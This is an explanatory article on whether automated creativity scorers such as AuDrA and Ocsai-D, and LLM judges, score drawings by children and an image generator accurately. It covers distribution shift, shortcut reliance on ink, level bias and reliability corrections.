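# Do automated judges trained on one group's drawings or text score other groups' work correctly?

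## How automated judges learn to score, and what changes when the producers change

An automated scorer, or automated judge, is a model that scores the quality of open-ended work such as a drawing, an essay or a chatbot's answer. Psychologists use automated scorers on creativity tests, testing companies use them on essays, and AI developers use them to compare the outputs of language models. Their main attraction is that they save work for human raters, who need training and may have thousands of items to score. Patterson, Barbot and colleagues (2023), in *AuDrA*, point out that tired raters also give less reliable scores.

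Most scorers learn from people's ratings of work by one group of producers, the people or machines that made the work. This group is the training population. Users often then apply the scorer to a new population, meaning producers of a kind that is absent or rare in the training data. For example, a scorer trained on students' drawings may be used to score drawings by six-year-olds or by an image generator. The scorer can then make two separate errors. It may rank the new items in the wrong order, or it may rank them well but score the whole group too high or too low.

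### How developers build a scorer

Developers build supervised scorers, which learn from examples rated by people, in roughly the same way whatever kind of work is being scored. They collect items that many people made under the same instructions. Drawing research often uses the incomplete-shapes task, in which each participant is asked to turn a fragment of a line into an original drawing. Several raters score each item, often from 1 to 5, and the developers combine those scores into one rating.

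Raters differ in severity, so an item's plain average depends partly on who rated it. Many teams therefore convert each rater's scores to z-scores before averaging, by subtracting that rater's mean and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. A harsh rater's 3 and a generous rater's 4 can then count the same. But z-scoring can also erase real differences between groups. If one set of raters scores only adults' drawings and another scores only children's, both groups end up with an average of zero. Any real difference in quality between the groups is then missing from the data, so nobody can use the data to check whether a scorer gets that difference right.

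To fit a scorer for drawings, developers usually start from a neural network that can already recognise objects in photographs. They replace its last layer, which picks a label such as "chair", with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the network's weights over many passes until that number is as close as possible to the composite ratings. Finally, they test the scorer on items kept out of the fitting, nearly always a random share. Patterson and colleagues used 70% of their main set for fitting, 10% for choosing settings and 20% for the final test. Panfilova, Valueva and Ilyin (2024), in *The application of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, split theirs 70%, 15% and 15%.

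A general-purpose language model can also judge work without this fitting if a user prompts it with grading instructions. The population it was trained on is much harder to identify, but the same questions about agreement with human raters arise.

### Why a random split is uninformative about new producers

A scorer that does well on a random held-out set has done more than memorise its training items. But the held-out items come from the same kinds of producers as the training items, in about the same proportions.

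Panfilova and colleagues' data illustrate how a scorer can fail on a small group and still do well overall. Their 1,823 participants, aged 6 to 45, completed a standard drawing test that experts scored for creativity, and the best network accounted for 76% of the variance in the experts' scores on the test drawings. Only 132 participants came from the project that tested children aged 6 to 10, so a random 15% test set would include about twenty of them. If a scorer gave all twenty their group's average score, and so could not rank them at all, but matched the network on everyone else, it would still account for about 70% of the variance (assuming the children's scores vary as much as other people's). A group that is missing from the data has no effect on the figure.

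The problem is worse when each person supplies many items. In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier to identify six activities, such as walking and sitting, from smartphone sensor recordings of 30 people. When they split the recordings at random, the error was about 2%, even with data from only two people. When they tested on people absent from the training data, the error was 27% with two people in the data set and fell to between 7% and 9% with thirty. The random split put recordings of the same person in both the training and test data, so the classifier could use that person's way of moving to identify the activity.

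Their rule is that the test data should differ from the training data in the same way that the data in actual use will. For a scorer that will later score children's work, this suggests a held-out group test, in which the developers exclude all children's work from training and then test on it.

### Three changes that look alike from outside

X denotes the features of an item that a scorer can use, and Y denotes its composite rating. Fitting a scorer means estimating the typical Y for each X. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For scorers, three cases are worth separating.

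The work may only look different. This is called covariate shift, where the mix of work changes but the rating that a given piece would receive does not. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it with cartoons. A drawing scorer faces something similar when it goes from adults' steady lines to children's wobbly ones, if raters apply the same standards to both. Covariate shift is the mildest case in principle, since the rule the scorer has to learn is unchanged. But Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, stress that this advantage is assured only for variation that the training data cover.

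The relationship between a visible feature and quality may also change, which is called concept shift. For example, adults may usually shade densely when they are building up a scene, and raters reward the scene. An image generator can produce dense texture as easily around a dull idea as around a good one, so the same measured density goes with a lower rating on average.

An automated scorer can misjudge a new group's drawings even though raters who don't know who made two identical drawings should rate them alike, because the scorer works from less information than the raters do. It may reduce each drawing to a few crude features, or the raters may have information that the scorer never receives. Castro and colleagues describe a medical example, in which a radiologist's report on a scan may partly rest on blood tests that no model can find in the image.

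Separating covariate shift from concept shift is not always possible, even in theory. A usual measure of concept shift is the average of $|f_S(x) - f_T(x)|$, where $f_S$ gives the label of an item $x$ in the training data and $f_T$ gives its label in the new data. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that this measure can take any value when the new items have features that never occur in training, because $f_S(x)$ is undefined for those items. They instead find the closest overall matching of new items to training items and compare the labels within each matched pair. So if an image generator's pictures resemble nothing that people drew, someone has to choose which human drawings to compare them with before anyone can say whether a given feature still means the same thing.

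The last possibility is that the raters or their standards differ, rather than the producers. Castro and colleagues call this annotation shift and treat it as the counterpart of concept shift, since in both cases the rating for a given X changes. But a team can fix annotation shift by having one panel re-rate the work, whereas true concept shift requires changing the scorer.

In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026), a single language model scored 1,600 summaries of news articles, each also rated separately by three experts and five crowdworkers. Across four aspects of quality, the model's scores correlated 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' average. The crowdworkers were still consistent with one another, since each one's ratings correlated above 0.61 with the average of the other four. The experts' average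 predicted the crowdworkers' average as poorly as the model's scores did. The two panels also worked differently (the experts rated twice, and could see each other's first scores the second time), so the cause of the gap remains open. If the experts had rated one group's summaries and the crowdworkers another's, the same correlations would have made the model look like a scorer that fails on new producers.

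### Shortcuts, and the case of ink

A scorer can come to depend on something as crude as shading because nothing in the training data discourages it. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use the term shortcut for a decision rule that does well on data like the training data and fails elsewhere. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) and position (the stars always appeared in two particular corners and the moons in the other two) would each have worked as a rule. All three rules do equally well on a random held-out share of the data. The network had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes moved.

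The obvious shortcut for scoring drawings is to measure the amount of ink. People who work out an elaborate idea tend to draw more and get higher creativity ratings, so ink predicts the ratings fairly well in the training population. But some small children scribble over the whole page, and a scorer that relies on ink will rank their drawings first, which is an error of order. If children use more ink than adults overall, it will also score the whole group too high.

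Patterson and colleagues count the inked pixels in each drawing and test whether their scorer, AuDrA, agrees with human raters better than the pixel count does. This is a sensible check, and a scorer that only ties with the pixel count fails it. But passing doesn't rule out a bias toward ink. A scorer that depended half on the amount of ink and half on something subtler would comfortably beat the pixel count and still overrate ink-heavy scribbles.

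Simple surface features can also predict ratings of text. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 set-ups of language-model judges with a simple regression on weighted word counts. The test material was AI responses to workplace tasks, rated by people with experience in the occupation. Where a worker had preferred one response to another, the best judge among those with near-complete data agreed with the worker 65.8% of the time, and the regression agreed 64.3% of the time.

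### Order and level

Rank agreement is how well a scorer orders items as human raters do. Level bias is a scorer's tendency to place one group too high or too low compared with human raters. In an invented example on a nine-point scale, a scorer matches the raters exactly for adults but scores children four points lower than the raters do. It orders the items within each group as the raters do, but has a four-point level bias against children.

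| Producers | Human ratings | Human mean | Scorer's scores | Scorer's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5 |
| Children | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 |

Within each group, the scorer's scores correlate perfectly with the raters', but the raters place the children two points above the adults and the scorer places them two points below.

Pooling the ten drawings gives a correlation of 0.33, which would raise suspicion. But that figure depends on the groups being the same size. If children made only one drawing in twenty, with the same pattern of scores, the pooled correlation would be 0.83. Most people would publish that result, even though the judge would still score every child's drawing four points too low.

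Lyu and Thompson prove algebraically that multiplying all the scores in a group by a positive number and adding a constant preserves their order but can move the group's mean to any value. In their data, this also appears to be a practical problem. All 33 judge set-ups had an average score that differed reliably from the workers' average, 29 below and four above, with a median gap of −1.18 points on a nine-point scale. The workers found 61.1% of the responses acceptable, while the judges' figures ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%.

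An offset like this does little harm if it is the same for everybody, since one can subtract it. But if it differs between groups, the scorer's comparison of the groups is wrong, and one cannot detect the error from the scores alone.

### What the usual statistics measure

Studies in this literature often use Pearson and Spearman correlation. Pearson correlation (r) measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and adding a constant to one set does not change r. Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation computed on ranks, so it depends only on the order of the scores.

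The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between items and how much from the raters. It is the usual measure of inter-rater reliability, which is how consistently human raters score the same items. The consistency version of the ICC ignores constant differences between raters, while the absolute-agreement version counts them as error. In *Intraclass correlation*, Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019) recommend computing both, because a consistency value clearly above the agreement value is a sign of systematic bias.

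Quadratic weighted kappa measures agreement on an ordered scale such as essay grades. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. For the children in the table, the offset lowers kappa to 0.20 but leaves the Pearson correlation at 1. Pooling can still hide the offset, because when one drawing in twenty is a child's, the pooled kappa is 0.82.

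*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports the average absolute error alongside the correlations because a judge that is too strict by a constant amount can still have a high r. Even high agreement on the stricter statistics does not rule out false findings. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) examines how often a biased judge leads researchers to report a difference that does not exist. For ratings on ordered scales, and for most agreement statistics, including the intraclass correlation and weighted kappa, that risk was still high at an agreement of 0.90 and returned to its normal level only above 0.99.

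### Comparing correlations fairly

Suppose a scorer correlates 0.76 with raters on adults' drawings and 0.62 on children's. Before concluding that it works less well on children's drawings, we should rule out two ordinary explanations. Each can be checked with a formula.

One is that the children's ratings are noisier. Noise in either measure drags a correlation down, which psychologists call attenuation. Charles Spearman's formula, which Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, takes as a starting point, is

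$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{rel}_1 \times \text{rel}_2}}$$

where rel₁ and rel₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures. A fitted scorer normally gives the same drawing the same score every time, so one can set its reliability to 1. The best correlation it could reach is then the square root of the raters' reliability. If the composite ratings have a reliability of 0.90 for adults and 0.60 for children, a scorer whose true correlation is 0.80 in both groups will show 0.76 and 0.62. The apparent failure on children is all in the ratings.

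Having few raters can greatly limit how well a model's scores correlate with human ratings. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing (2026)* uses images that people rated for perceived safety. A single rating had a reliability of 0.138, so the highest correlation a model could reach was 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty.

Moss warns that reliabilities are themselves estimates. With an observed correlation of 0.6, two five-item scales that each have a reliability of 0.5, and samples of 100, the standard method gives a 95% interval for the true correlation with a lower bound of 0.95. Allowing for uncertainty in the reliabilities reduces that bound to 0.84. The correction also doesn't fix the problem in Narayanan's data. The crowdworkers' average had a reliability of about 0.83, so correcting the judge's average correlation with it,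 0.04, leaves it at about 0.04.

The other dull explanation is a narrower range of quality. If the children's drawings are all of roughly similar quality, even a good scorer will struggle to order them. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the standard correction, due to Robert Thorndike:

$$r_{\text{wide}} = \frac{(S/s)\, r}{\sqrt{1 + r^2\,(S^2/s^2 - 1)}}$$

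Here r is the correlation in the narrow group, and s and S are the standard deviations of quality in the narrow and wide groups. A correlation of 0.50 among children whose ratings spread half as widely as the adults' corresponds to 0.76 at the adults' spread. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship between scores and ratings, with equal scatter along the line. It was made for admissions tests, where the narrow group is selected from the wide one. The children were not selected from the adults, so the result here is best read as hypothetical.

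*Beyond Correlation (2024)* recomputed the correlations between automatic audio-quality scores and listeners' ratings within narrower bands of quality. The results differed markedly from the correlations for the full data.

The two explanations are also connected, because reliability depends on how much the items really differ. The same raters, making errors of the same size, are less reliable on a more uniform group. If real differences have a variance of 4 and errors a variance of 1, reliability is 0.80. If the spread of quality is half as wide, the variance of real differences falls to 1 and reliability drops to 0.50. A team therefore cannot assume that the reliability it measured on adults' drawings holds for children's drawings. Neither formula applies to level bias, because a correlation contains no information about level.

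### Why human ratings are the yardstick

All of this treats human ratings as the standard to match. Panfilova and colleagues call it a paradox that researchers criticise expert ratings as subjective, build a model to replace them, and then judge the model by how well it reproduces them. The problem has no obvious solution, because every available measure of a drawing's originality depends on somebody's opinion, whereas a thermometer can be checked against the boiling point of water. Researchers can still use many raters and check that they agree.

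That agreement may itself depend on whose work is being rated. Raters may find children's drawings harder to make out, which would lower reliability for that group alone. They may also allow for the artist's age. A teacher who knows that a six-year-old drew a picture may give it a 4, when the same picture by an adult would get a 2. A scorer given only the drawing will then look biased against children, when the real question is whether age should count. Patterson and colleagues told their raters that the drawings came from a range of people, including adults and children, and it is hard to know how each rater used that information. The cleanest comparison comes from one panel that rates both groups' work in a single shuffled pile, without knowing who made what.

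## A drawing scorer and what its own tests covered

Researchers have applied AuDrA to drawings by young children, by an image generator and by language models. How much to trust those scores depends partly on what its developers, Patterson and colleagues, had already tested. They tested it on held-out drawings and on three further datasets, each less like the training data.

### From a line fragment to a score

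The drawings come from a task proposed in *The Dynamics of Creative Ideation* (Barbot, 2018) to replace older creativity tests. Those tests usually ask for as many responses as possible to one prompt, so the results depend heavily on the prompt and on how many responses a person gives. Barbot's task presents a series of prompts on a digital device and asks for one original response to each, with no time limit. In the incomplete-shapes version, every prompt is an abstract fragment. In Barbot's example, one person turns the fragment into a mushroom and another into "singing in the rain".

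Patterson and colleagues collected 11,075 of these drawings and recruited 50 Penn State undergraduates, with an average age of 19, to rate them from 1 to 5. Each student rated only some of the drawings. The researchers told the students to judge the idea, not artistic skill. The students saw each drawing with a label from its creator explaining what it showed.

AuDrA never receives the labels, so it can't give credit for an idea that only the label makes clear, as a student can after reading that two smudges are a couple holding hands in the rain. This disadvantage is probably greatest for drawings that are hard to make out. *Pencils to Pixels* (Nath, del Cuvillo y Schröder and Stevenson, 2025) reports that about 25% of the children's drawings in its collection were hard to interpret, compared with 16% of the adults'.

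The scorer is a modified ResNet-18, an 18-layer network already trained to sort over a million photographs into 1,000 categories. Patterson and colleagues changed it to output a score, tried 505 combinations of settings and used the best one to train it for 136 passes through the training drawings. They trained it to predict a statistical estimate of each drawing's creativity that allows for differences between raters. Plain averages of z-scores worked about equally well as targets.

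They split the main dataset at random by drawing, not by person. Since people who do this task usually make several drawings, the same person's work could be in both the training and test sets. The same kind of overlap raised the test scores of Saeb and colleagues' activity classifier.

### Four tests, from near to far

The table lists the tests in order of distance from the training data. "Ink" is the correlation between the number of inked pixels and the human ratings. The last column shows AuDrA's correlation after correcting for noise in the ratings with Spearman's formula.

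| Test set | Drawings | Raters | AuDrA | Ink | Rater reliability | AuDrA, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out drawings, same raters | 2,216 | 50 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| New raters, first set | 670 | 3 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| New raters, second set | 722 | 6 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| New task and new raters | 679 | 3 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

After the correction, noise among the three raters in the first new-rater set is enough to explain the small drop from 0.80 to 0.76. Noise explains none of the drop to 0.65 in the second set, because its six raters were as consistent as the original fifty. Those six may have had different standards, the drawings may have varied less in quality, or a different sort of person may have made them. Both sets came from separate experiments, and the paper doesn't describe the participants in either, so it's unclear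 whether the scorer did worse because the drawings came from different people.

The last test set uses a variant of the task in which people start from a recognisable object, such as a pair of scissors, instead of an abstract fragment. Patterson and colleagues treat the result as a limit on AuDrA's ability to handle new tasks, which seems reasonable. But the artists and raters changed too, so the test can't show how much of the drop the task alone caused.

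None of these tests could have detected a level bias, because Patterson and colleagues rescaled the ratings in each dataset separately, so that the lowest-rated drawing in each got 0 and the highest got 1. This was reasonable, since most of the datasets had different raters and pooling the ratings would have let the training data influence the test scores. But, like z-scoring, it erases real differences in quality between the datasets. The average squared error rises from 0.009 on the held-out drawings to 0.037 on the object task, but some of that rise may come from the rescaling.

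### How much of the score is ink

AuDrA beats the pixel count on every test set, by 0.39 on the held-out drawings but by only 0.09 on the object task. Patterson and colleagues conclude that AuDrA learned more than the rule that more ink means more creativity. That conclusion is sound, although the true margin on the held-out drawings is probably smaller than 0.39.

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Lines, Big Ideas*, found a rank correlation of 0.60 between ink and ratings on the same test drawings. The Pearson correlation was 0.41. A gap this large suggests that the relationship is curved, or that a few nearly black drawings distort the Pearson figure. When they ran AuDrA themselves, its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.80. That is 0.20 higher than ink's, about half of the published margin.

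Another way to look for a bias toward ink is to correlate AuDrA's scores with the pixel count directly. *PainterBench* (2026), a drawing test for language models, puts this rank correlation at 0.69 for human drawings. That is higher than the 0.60 between ink and the human ratings, so AuDrA may seem to depend on ink too much. But some excess is normal. Human ratings contain noise, along with reactions to things that a scorer can't see, and a good scorer's output leaves both out. Its scores therefore follow each visible feature more closely than the ratings do. If a scorer's errors are unrelated to ink, then

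$$r_{\text{score, ink}} = \frac{r_{\text{rating, ink}}}{r_{\text{score, rating}}} = \frac{0.60}{0.80} = 0.75$$

The formula is exact for Pearson correlations but only approximate for rank correlations. Even so, 0.69 does not indicate that AuDrA relies too much on ink when scoring drawings like those it was trained on. The problem arises with producers whose use of ink is less related to their ideas.

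### Why weak drawings score too high

In all tests, AuDrA tended to overrate the drawings that people liked least and underrate the ones they liked most. Patterson and colleagues suggest this happens because the training data contain few very good or very bad drawings, and because people rate those less reliably. They also think that a network of this kind can't represent the concepts that make some drawings stand out.

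I would expect much of this pattern even without those causes.

Training an imperfect scorer to minimise squared error makes its scores fall closer to the average than the raters' scores do. With a correlation of 0.80, a drawing that raters place two standard deviations above the mean would get a score about 1.3 of those standard deviations above it, on average (2 × 0.80²). On the Creativity Assessment Platform (CAP), a free website that offers AuDrA, scores can run from 0 to 1 but tend to fall between 0.25 and 0.75, according to its documentation.

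This flaw is minor for a single drawing, but it can distort comparisons between groups. If one group's drawings are mostly weak and another's are mostly strong, the scorer may pull both averages toward the middle and understate the difference.

On the object task, the errors were largest for the weakest drawings. Patterson and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which they didn't test. During training, people who turned an abstract fragment into a closed, recognisable figure may have tended to get higher ratings. The object task starts with a recognisable figure, so AuDrA may give a high score to a drawing with almost nothing added. If so, AuDrA relies on a shortcut that stops working when the starting image changes.

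### Who made the training drawings

Patterson and colleagues never break down their results by who made the drawings. Nath and colleagues say AuDrA was trained on adult drawings, and use this to explain why it agrees less well with experts on other groups' work. But the instructions to AuDrA's raters mentioned children as well as adults.

The ages of the people who made the drawings are hard to find. The AuDrA paper gives an average age only for the raters. CAP's documentation says the drawings and ratings came mainly from Belgium and the United States, but gives no ages. Barbot's article describes a method and reports no sample of participants.

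So "trained on adults" is at best unconfirmed. "Trained on adults and children" adds little, because the children could be five or fifteen, and could have made 1% of the drawings or 40%. These details matter for interpreting any later failure on young children's work. If the training data included no drawings by young children, the obvious remedy is to add some. If it already included plenty, the problem more likely lies in what a network can learn from such drawings without their labels.

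The missing test would be easy to run if the drawings had ages attached. It would compute the correlation and the average error separately for each age group, using ratings on a common scale. Lin and colleagues made a similar comparison by subject. They had six students label every drawing as a human, animal, plant, object or something else, and found that the rank correlation between ink and ratings ranged from 0.54 for humans to 0.66 for "other".

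Lin and colleagues trained their own scorer on the same data as AuDrA and tested it on the same four sets. It reached correlations of 0.87 on the held-out drawings, 0.79 and 0.73 with new raters, and 0.49 on the object task. These were better than AuDrA's published results on every set except the object task, which was new to the scorer. They didn't separate the results by artist either.

The gap matters for one use that Patterson and colleagues propose, tracking how people's visual creativity develops over time. Such a study compares drawings made at different ages, so if the scorer rates drawings too high or too low, it must do so by the same amount at every age.

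They also expect AuDrA to be more accurate when researchers average its scores over several drawings by the same person. Averaging should reduce errors that vary from drawing to drawing. But if AuDrA gives a child lower scores for shaky lines, it will probably do so on every drawing, and averaging won't remove that error.

### A second scorer from the same drawings

Ocsai-D, also called OSC-Figural, is the other drawing scorer that researchers often use. In *Automated Scoring of Figural Tests of Creativity with Computer Vision*, Acar, Organisciak and Dumas (2025) applied several methods to the same 11,075 drawings. The best method, a vision transformer (a newer type of image network), correlated at 0.85 with the human ratings.

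Both scorers learned from the same drawings and the same fifty students' ratings, so their agreement about a six-year-old's drawing is not independent evidence that the score is correct. They may both be right, or they may share an error that comes from the training data.

Acar and colleagues also worked with drawings from the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, in which people draw pictures and give them titles. The test has two equivalent forms, A and B. A vision transformer trained on both forms reached a correlation of 0.64. A simpler method did about as well with only the titles as with only the drawings on Form A (correlations of 0.54 and 0.57), and did better with the titles on Form B (0.65 and 0.54). The titles evidently account for much of what earns a high score on this test, which is another reason to worry about scorers that use only the drawings.

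The study's abstract gives no information about who made the Torrance drawings. The test's publisher, Scholastic Testing Service, describes it as one of the measures US school districts use to identify gifted students. Schoolchildren may therefore have made some of the drawings, but how the test is usually used is only weak evidence of who made the drawings in this dataset.

### A version that rejects scribbles

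The original AuDrA learned only from genuine attempts at the task, so it could give a decent score to a scribble by someone who wasn't trying. Patterson, Pronchick and colleagues (2025), in *CAP*, introduced a version that rejects such responses. They collected 7,194 invalid responses, including scribbles and inappropriate drawings, scored each one 0, and retrained the network on these plus the original data.

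The new version's correlation on the enlarged test set was 0.94, but this is weak evidence of how well it judges creativity. Adding many items whose correct score is 0 greatly widens the range of scores, so a scorer can get a high correlation just by telling scribbles from real drawings. On the valid drawings alone, the correlation was still 0.80.

Judging by that second figure, the new version seems to reject very few genuine attempts by the people in the original dataset. If it had wrongly given a 0 to just 1% of the valid test drawings, the correlation would have fallen to roughly 0.75, assuming those drawings would otherwise have scored near the middle of the scale.

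Whether the same is true of small children depends on how many of them are in the dataset, which is unknown. Children's first attempts to draw a person are often scribbles, followed by circles and then "tadpole" figures with limbs attached directly to the head. A four-year-old's serious attempt at a dragon may look much like a bored adult's scribble, which the retrained network has learned to score 0. CAP also asks people to draw with a mouse, which probably makes a young child's lines less steady.

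If the filter does misfire in this way, it would cause both kinds of error. The youngest children's drawings would get the lowest scores regardless of their ideas, and the average for children as a group would be too low. The original version could make the opposite error, scoring a dense scribble too high because of the amount of ink. Two studies of the same children could then reach opposite conclusions because they used different versions of AuDrA.

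Patterson, Pronchick and colleagues built CAP for educators as well as researchers and expect some users to evaluate creativity lessons with it, so it is likely to receive young children's drawings. They report no separate test of the scribble filter on children's drawings. They warn that CAP's scorers may be inaccurate on AI-generated responses, because the training data came only from humans.

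## The same scorers on drawings by children, adults and an image generator

Nath and colleagues used AuDrA and Ocsai-D to score drawings by young children, adults and DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI. They then compared the scores with two experts' ratings, separately for each group. This comparison was missing from AuDrA's own tests. The automated scores agreed with the experts' ratings fairly well for people's drawings and poorly for the generator's. Of the three groups, the generator's drawings had the highest average automated score but the lowest average expert rating.

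### Where the drawings came from

The children were 148 pupils at a public Montessori school, 84 of them aged 4 to 6 and 64 aged 7 to 9. They worked in small groups in their classroom. Each child got a thick pencil and had five minutes to turn a line fragment printed on a sheet into a drawing. Every child did this with the same three fragments, which gave 444 drawings. Another 444 came from 148 adults, who completed the same fragments on Barbot's online testing platform.

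DALL-E 2 can fill in the missing parts of an image, so Nath and colleagues gave it the fragments as pictures to complete. All three of their prompts asked for a "creative minimalist" line drawing in black on white without shading. One asked for nothing more, one also asked for an everyday object or scene, and one also asked for a living figure. None mentioned the fragment. About two-thirds of the results ignored the fragment or added colour, so the researchers generated 1,350 images to get 450 valid ones. They describe no such selection for the people's drawings, so any effect of the selection would have favoured the generator.

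Two experts rated every drawing from 0 to 4, following the scoring rules for Barbot's task. Nath and colleagues averaged the two experts' ratings, and separately averaged AuDrA's and Ocsai-D's scores, so their results can't show whether one automated scorer did better than the other.

Both averages were highly reliable, at 0.82 for the experts and 0.90 for the two scorers. The scorers were trained on the same data, so the 0.90 is weak evidence that either is correct.

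### Order within each group

On adults' drawings, the scorers' average had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the experts' average. The correlation was 0.59 for all the children, 0.56 for the children aged 4 to 6, and about 0.30 for each of the generator's three prompts. Nath and colleagues attribute the lower figures to the scorers' training on adults' drawings, but the drop for children is small enough that it could be due to chance.

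The usual way to compare two correlations is Fisher's z test:

$$z = \frac{\operatorname{artanh}(r_1) - \operatorname{artanh}(r_2)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1 - 3} + \frac{1}{n_2 - 3}}}$$

Here r₁ and r₂ are the correlations and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of drawings. The artanh function stretches the scale near 1 so that sampling error is about the same size everywhere on it. The test treats the drawings as independent, but each person made three, and if the scorers misjudge one of a child's drawings because of its style, they will probably misjudge the others too. The last column of the table takes the opposite extreme and counts each person only once, so the right answer lies somewhere between the two columns.

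| Compared with adults (0.66) | Correlation | p, counting every drawing | p, counting each person once |
|---|---|---|---|
| All children | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Children aged 4 to 6 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Generator, any one prompt | 0.30 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |

The evidence that the scorers rank children's drawings less well than adults' is weak at most, and there is no good evidence that they rank both equally well. With each person counted once, the data are compatible with a true correlation for children anywhere from about 0.24 below the adults' to 0.06 above it.

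Chance can't explain the low correlation for the generator's drawings, but a narrow range of quality might explain some of it. Within each prompt, the experts' ratings of these drawings had a standard deviation of about 0.17, compared with 0.25 for adults' drawings. Correcting for this with Thorndike's formula raises the generator's correlation from 0.30 to only about 0.42. The standard deviation would have to be about 0.09 for a narrow range to explain the whole drop.

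That correction leaves out noise in the ratings, which matters more when the drawings are similar in quality. If the experts' errors were the same size for every group, the overall reliability of 0.82 would imply a reliability of about 0.83 for the adults' drawings but only 0.64 for the generator's. Correcting for both the similarity and the noise raises the generator's correlation to about 0.51, compared with 0.66 for the adults. The calculation is rough because it treats rank correlations as Pearson correlations and nobody has measured the experts' errors group by group. But it suggests that more than half of the apparent failure to rank the generator's drawings could come from their similarity and from having only two raters.

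### The level of each group

The averages are harder to explain away. The first gap in the table is the scorers' average for a group minus the experts' average, minus the same difference for adults. A positive number means that the scorers' ratings were higher relative to the experts' for that group than for adults.

| Group | Drawings | Experts' mean (SD) | Scorers' mean (SD) | Gap relative to adults | Gap in adult SDs |
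|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged 4 to 6 | 252 | 0.38 (0.26) | 0.50 (0.12) | +0.06 | +0.3 |
| Children aged 7 to 9 | 192 | 0.50 (0.24) | 0.53 (0.11) | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Adults | 444 | 0.43 (0.25) | 0.49 (0.12) | 0 | 0 |
| Generator, basic prompt | 150 | 0.21 (0.16) | 0.57 (0.08) | +0.30 | +1.5 |
| Generator, object or scene | 150 | 0.36 (0.17) | 0.62 (0.08) | +0.20 | +1.4 |
| Generator, living figure | 150 | 0.32 (0.18) | 0.61 (0.07) | +0.23 | +1.4 |

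The experts' ratings and the scorers' output can't be compared directly. Nath and colleagues rescaled the experts' ratings to run from 0 to 1, while the scorers' output, also between 0 and 1, clusters in the middle. A difference of 0.1 therefore means about twice as much on the scorers' scale. To correct for this, each group's distance from the adults is expressed in units of the adults' standard deviation on each scale, and the last column gives the difference between the two distances.

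For the older children's drawings, the gap changes sign between the two columns, so it would be rash to conclude that the scorers are too harsh or too generous. The scorers slightly overrate the younger children's drawings in both columns, placing them level with adults' drawings when experts placed them a little below.

The experts rated the generator's drawings about half a standard deviation below the adults' on average, while the scorers rated them about 0.9 standard deviations above. Stretching or shifting either scale can change the size of those differences but not their direction.

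The pull toward the middle that affects any imperfect scorer doesn't explain this result either. A scorer with a correlation of 0.66 would normally place a group like this about a third of a standard deviation below the adults. That would understate the difference, but these scorers reversed it.

The scorers did better at comparing the two age groups of children. Experts rated the older children's drawings 0.5 adult standard deviations higher than the younger children's, and the scorers rated them 0.25 higher. A researcher who used these scorers to study how creativity develops would therefore find only about half as much growth between the ages of 4 and 9. Most of that shortfall comes from the usual tendency of predicted scores to fall closer to the average. The scorers also agreed with the experts about which of the generator's prompts worked best and which worked worst, despite their large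 error about the generator as a whole.

Across all 1,338 drawings, the rank correlation was 0.36, well below the figures for children and adults. The pooled correlation was low enough to suggest a problem only because the generator had made a third of the drawings. The means and standard deviations in the table imply a pooled Pearson correlation of about 0.40 for the actual mix and about 0.62 without the generator. If the generator had made one drawing in twenty, it would have been about 0.58, and few people would have suspected a problem.

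### What went with a high score

Nath and colleagues then used regression to find which properties of a drawing predicted each kind of score. They measured ink density as the percentage of black pixels. They measured distance from the fragment by comparing each drawing with the bare fragment using CLIP, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers reflecting mostly what the image shows. To measure unusual content, they had the language model GPT-4o write a short caption for every drawing and calculated how far each caption was from the ten most similar ones. An expert judged about 83% of the captions correct.

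| Property of the drawing | Weight in experts' ratings | Weight in scorers' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ink density | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Distance from the bare fragment | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Unusual content (captions) | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Unusual appearance (images) | −0.04 | 0.10 |
| Use of the fragment | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Hard to interpret | −0.77 | 0.03 |

The automated scores depended mainly on the amount of ink and on distance from the fragment. Experts also rewarded that distance, but they marked down drawings they couldn't make out and gave credit for building the fragment into the picture. Neither recognisability nor use of the fragment measurably affected the automated scores. A drawing with plenty of ink and no recognisable subject could therefore get a high automated score and a low one from the experts.

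In Nath and colleagues' figures, the experts' weight on ink density was statistically significant and almost the same as their weight on use of the fragment. These figures don't support the paper's description of ink density as an ineffective predictor of the experts' ratings. The scorers differed from the experts by giving ink about three times as much weight.

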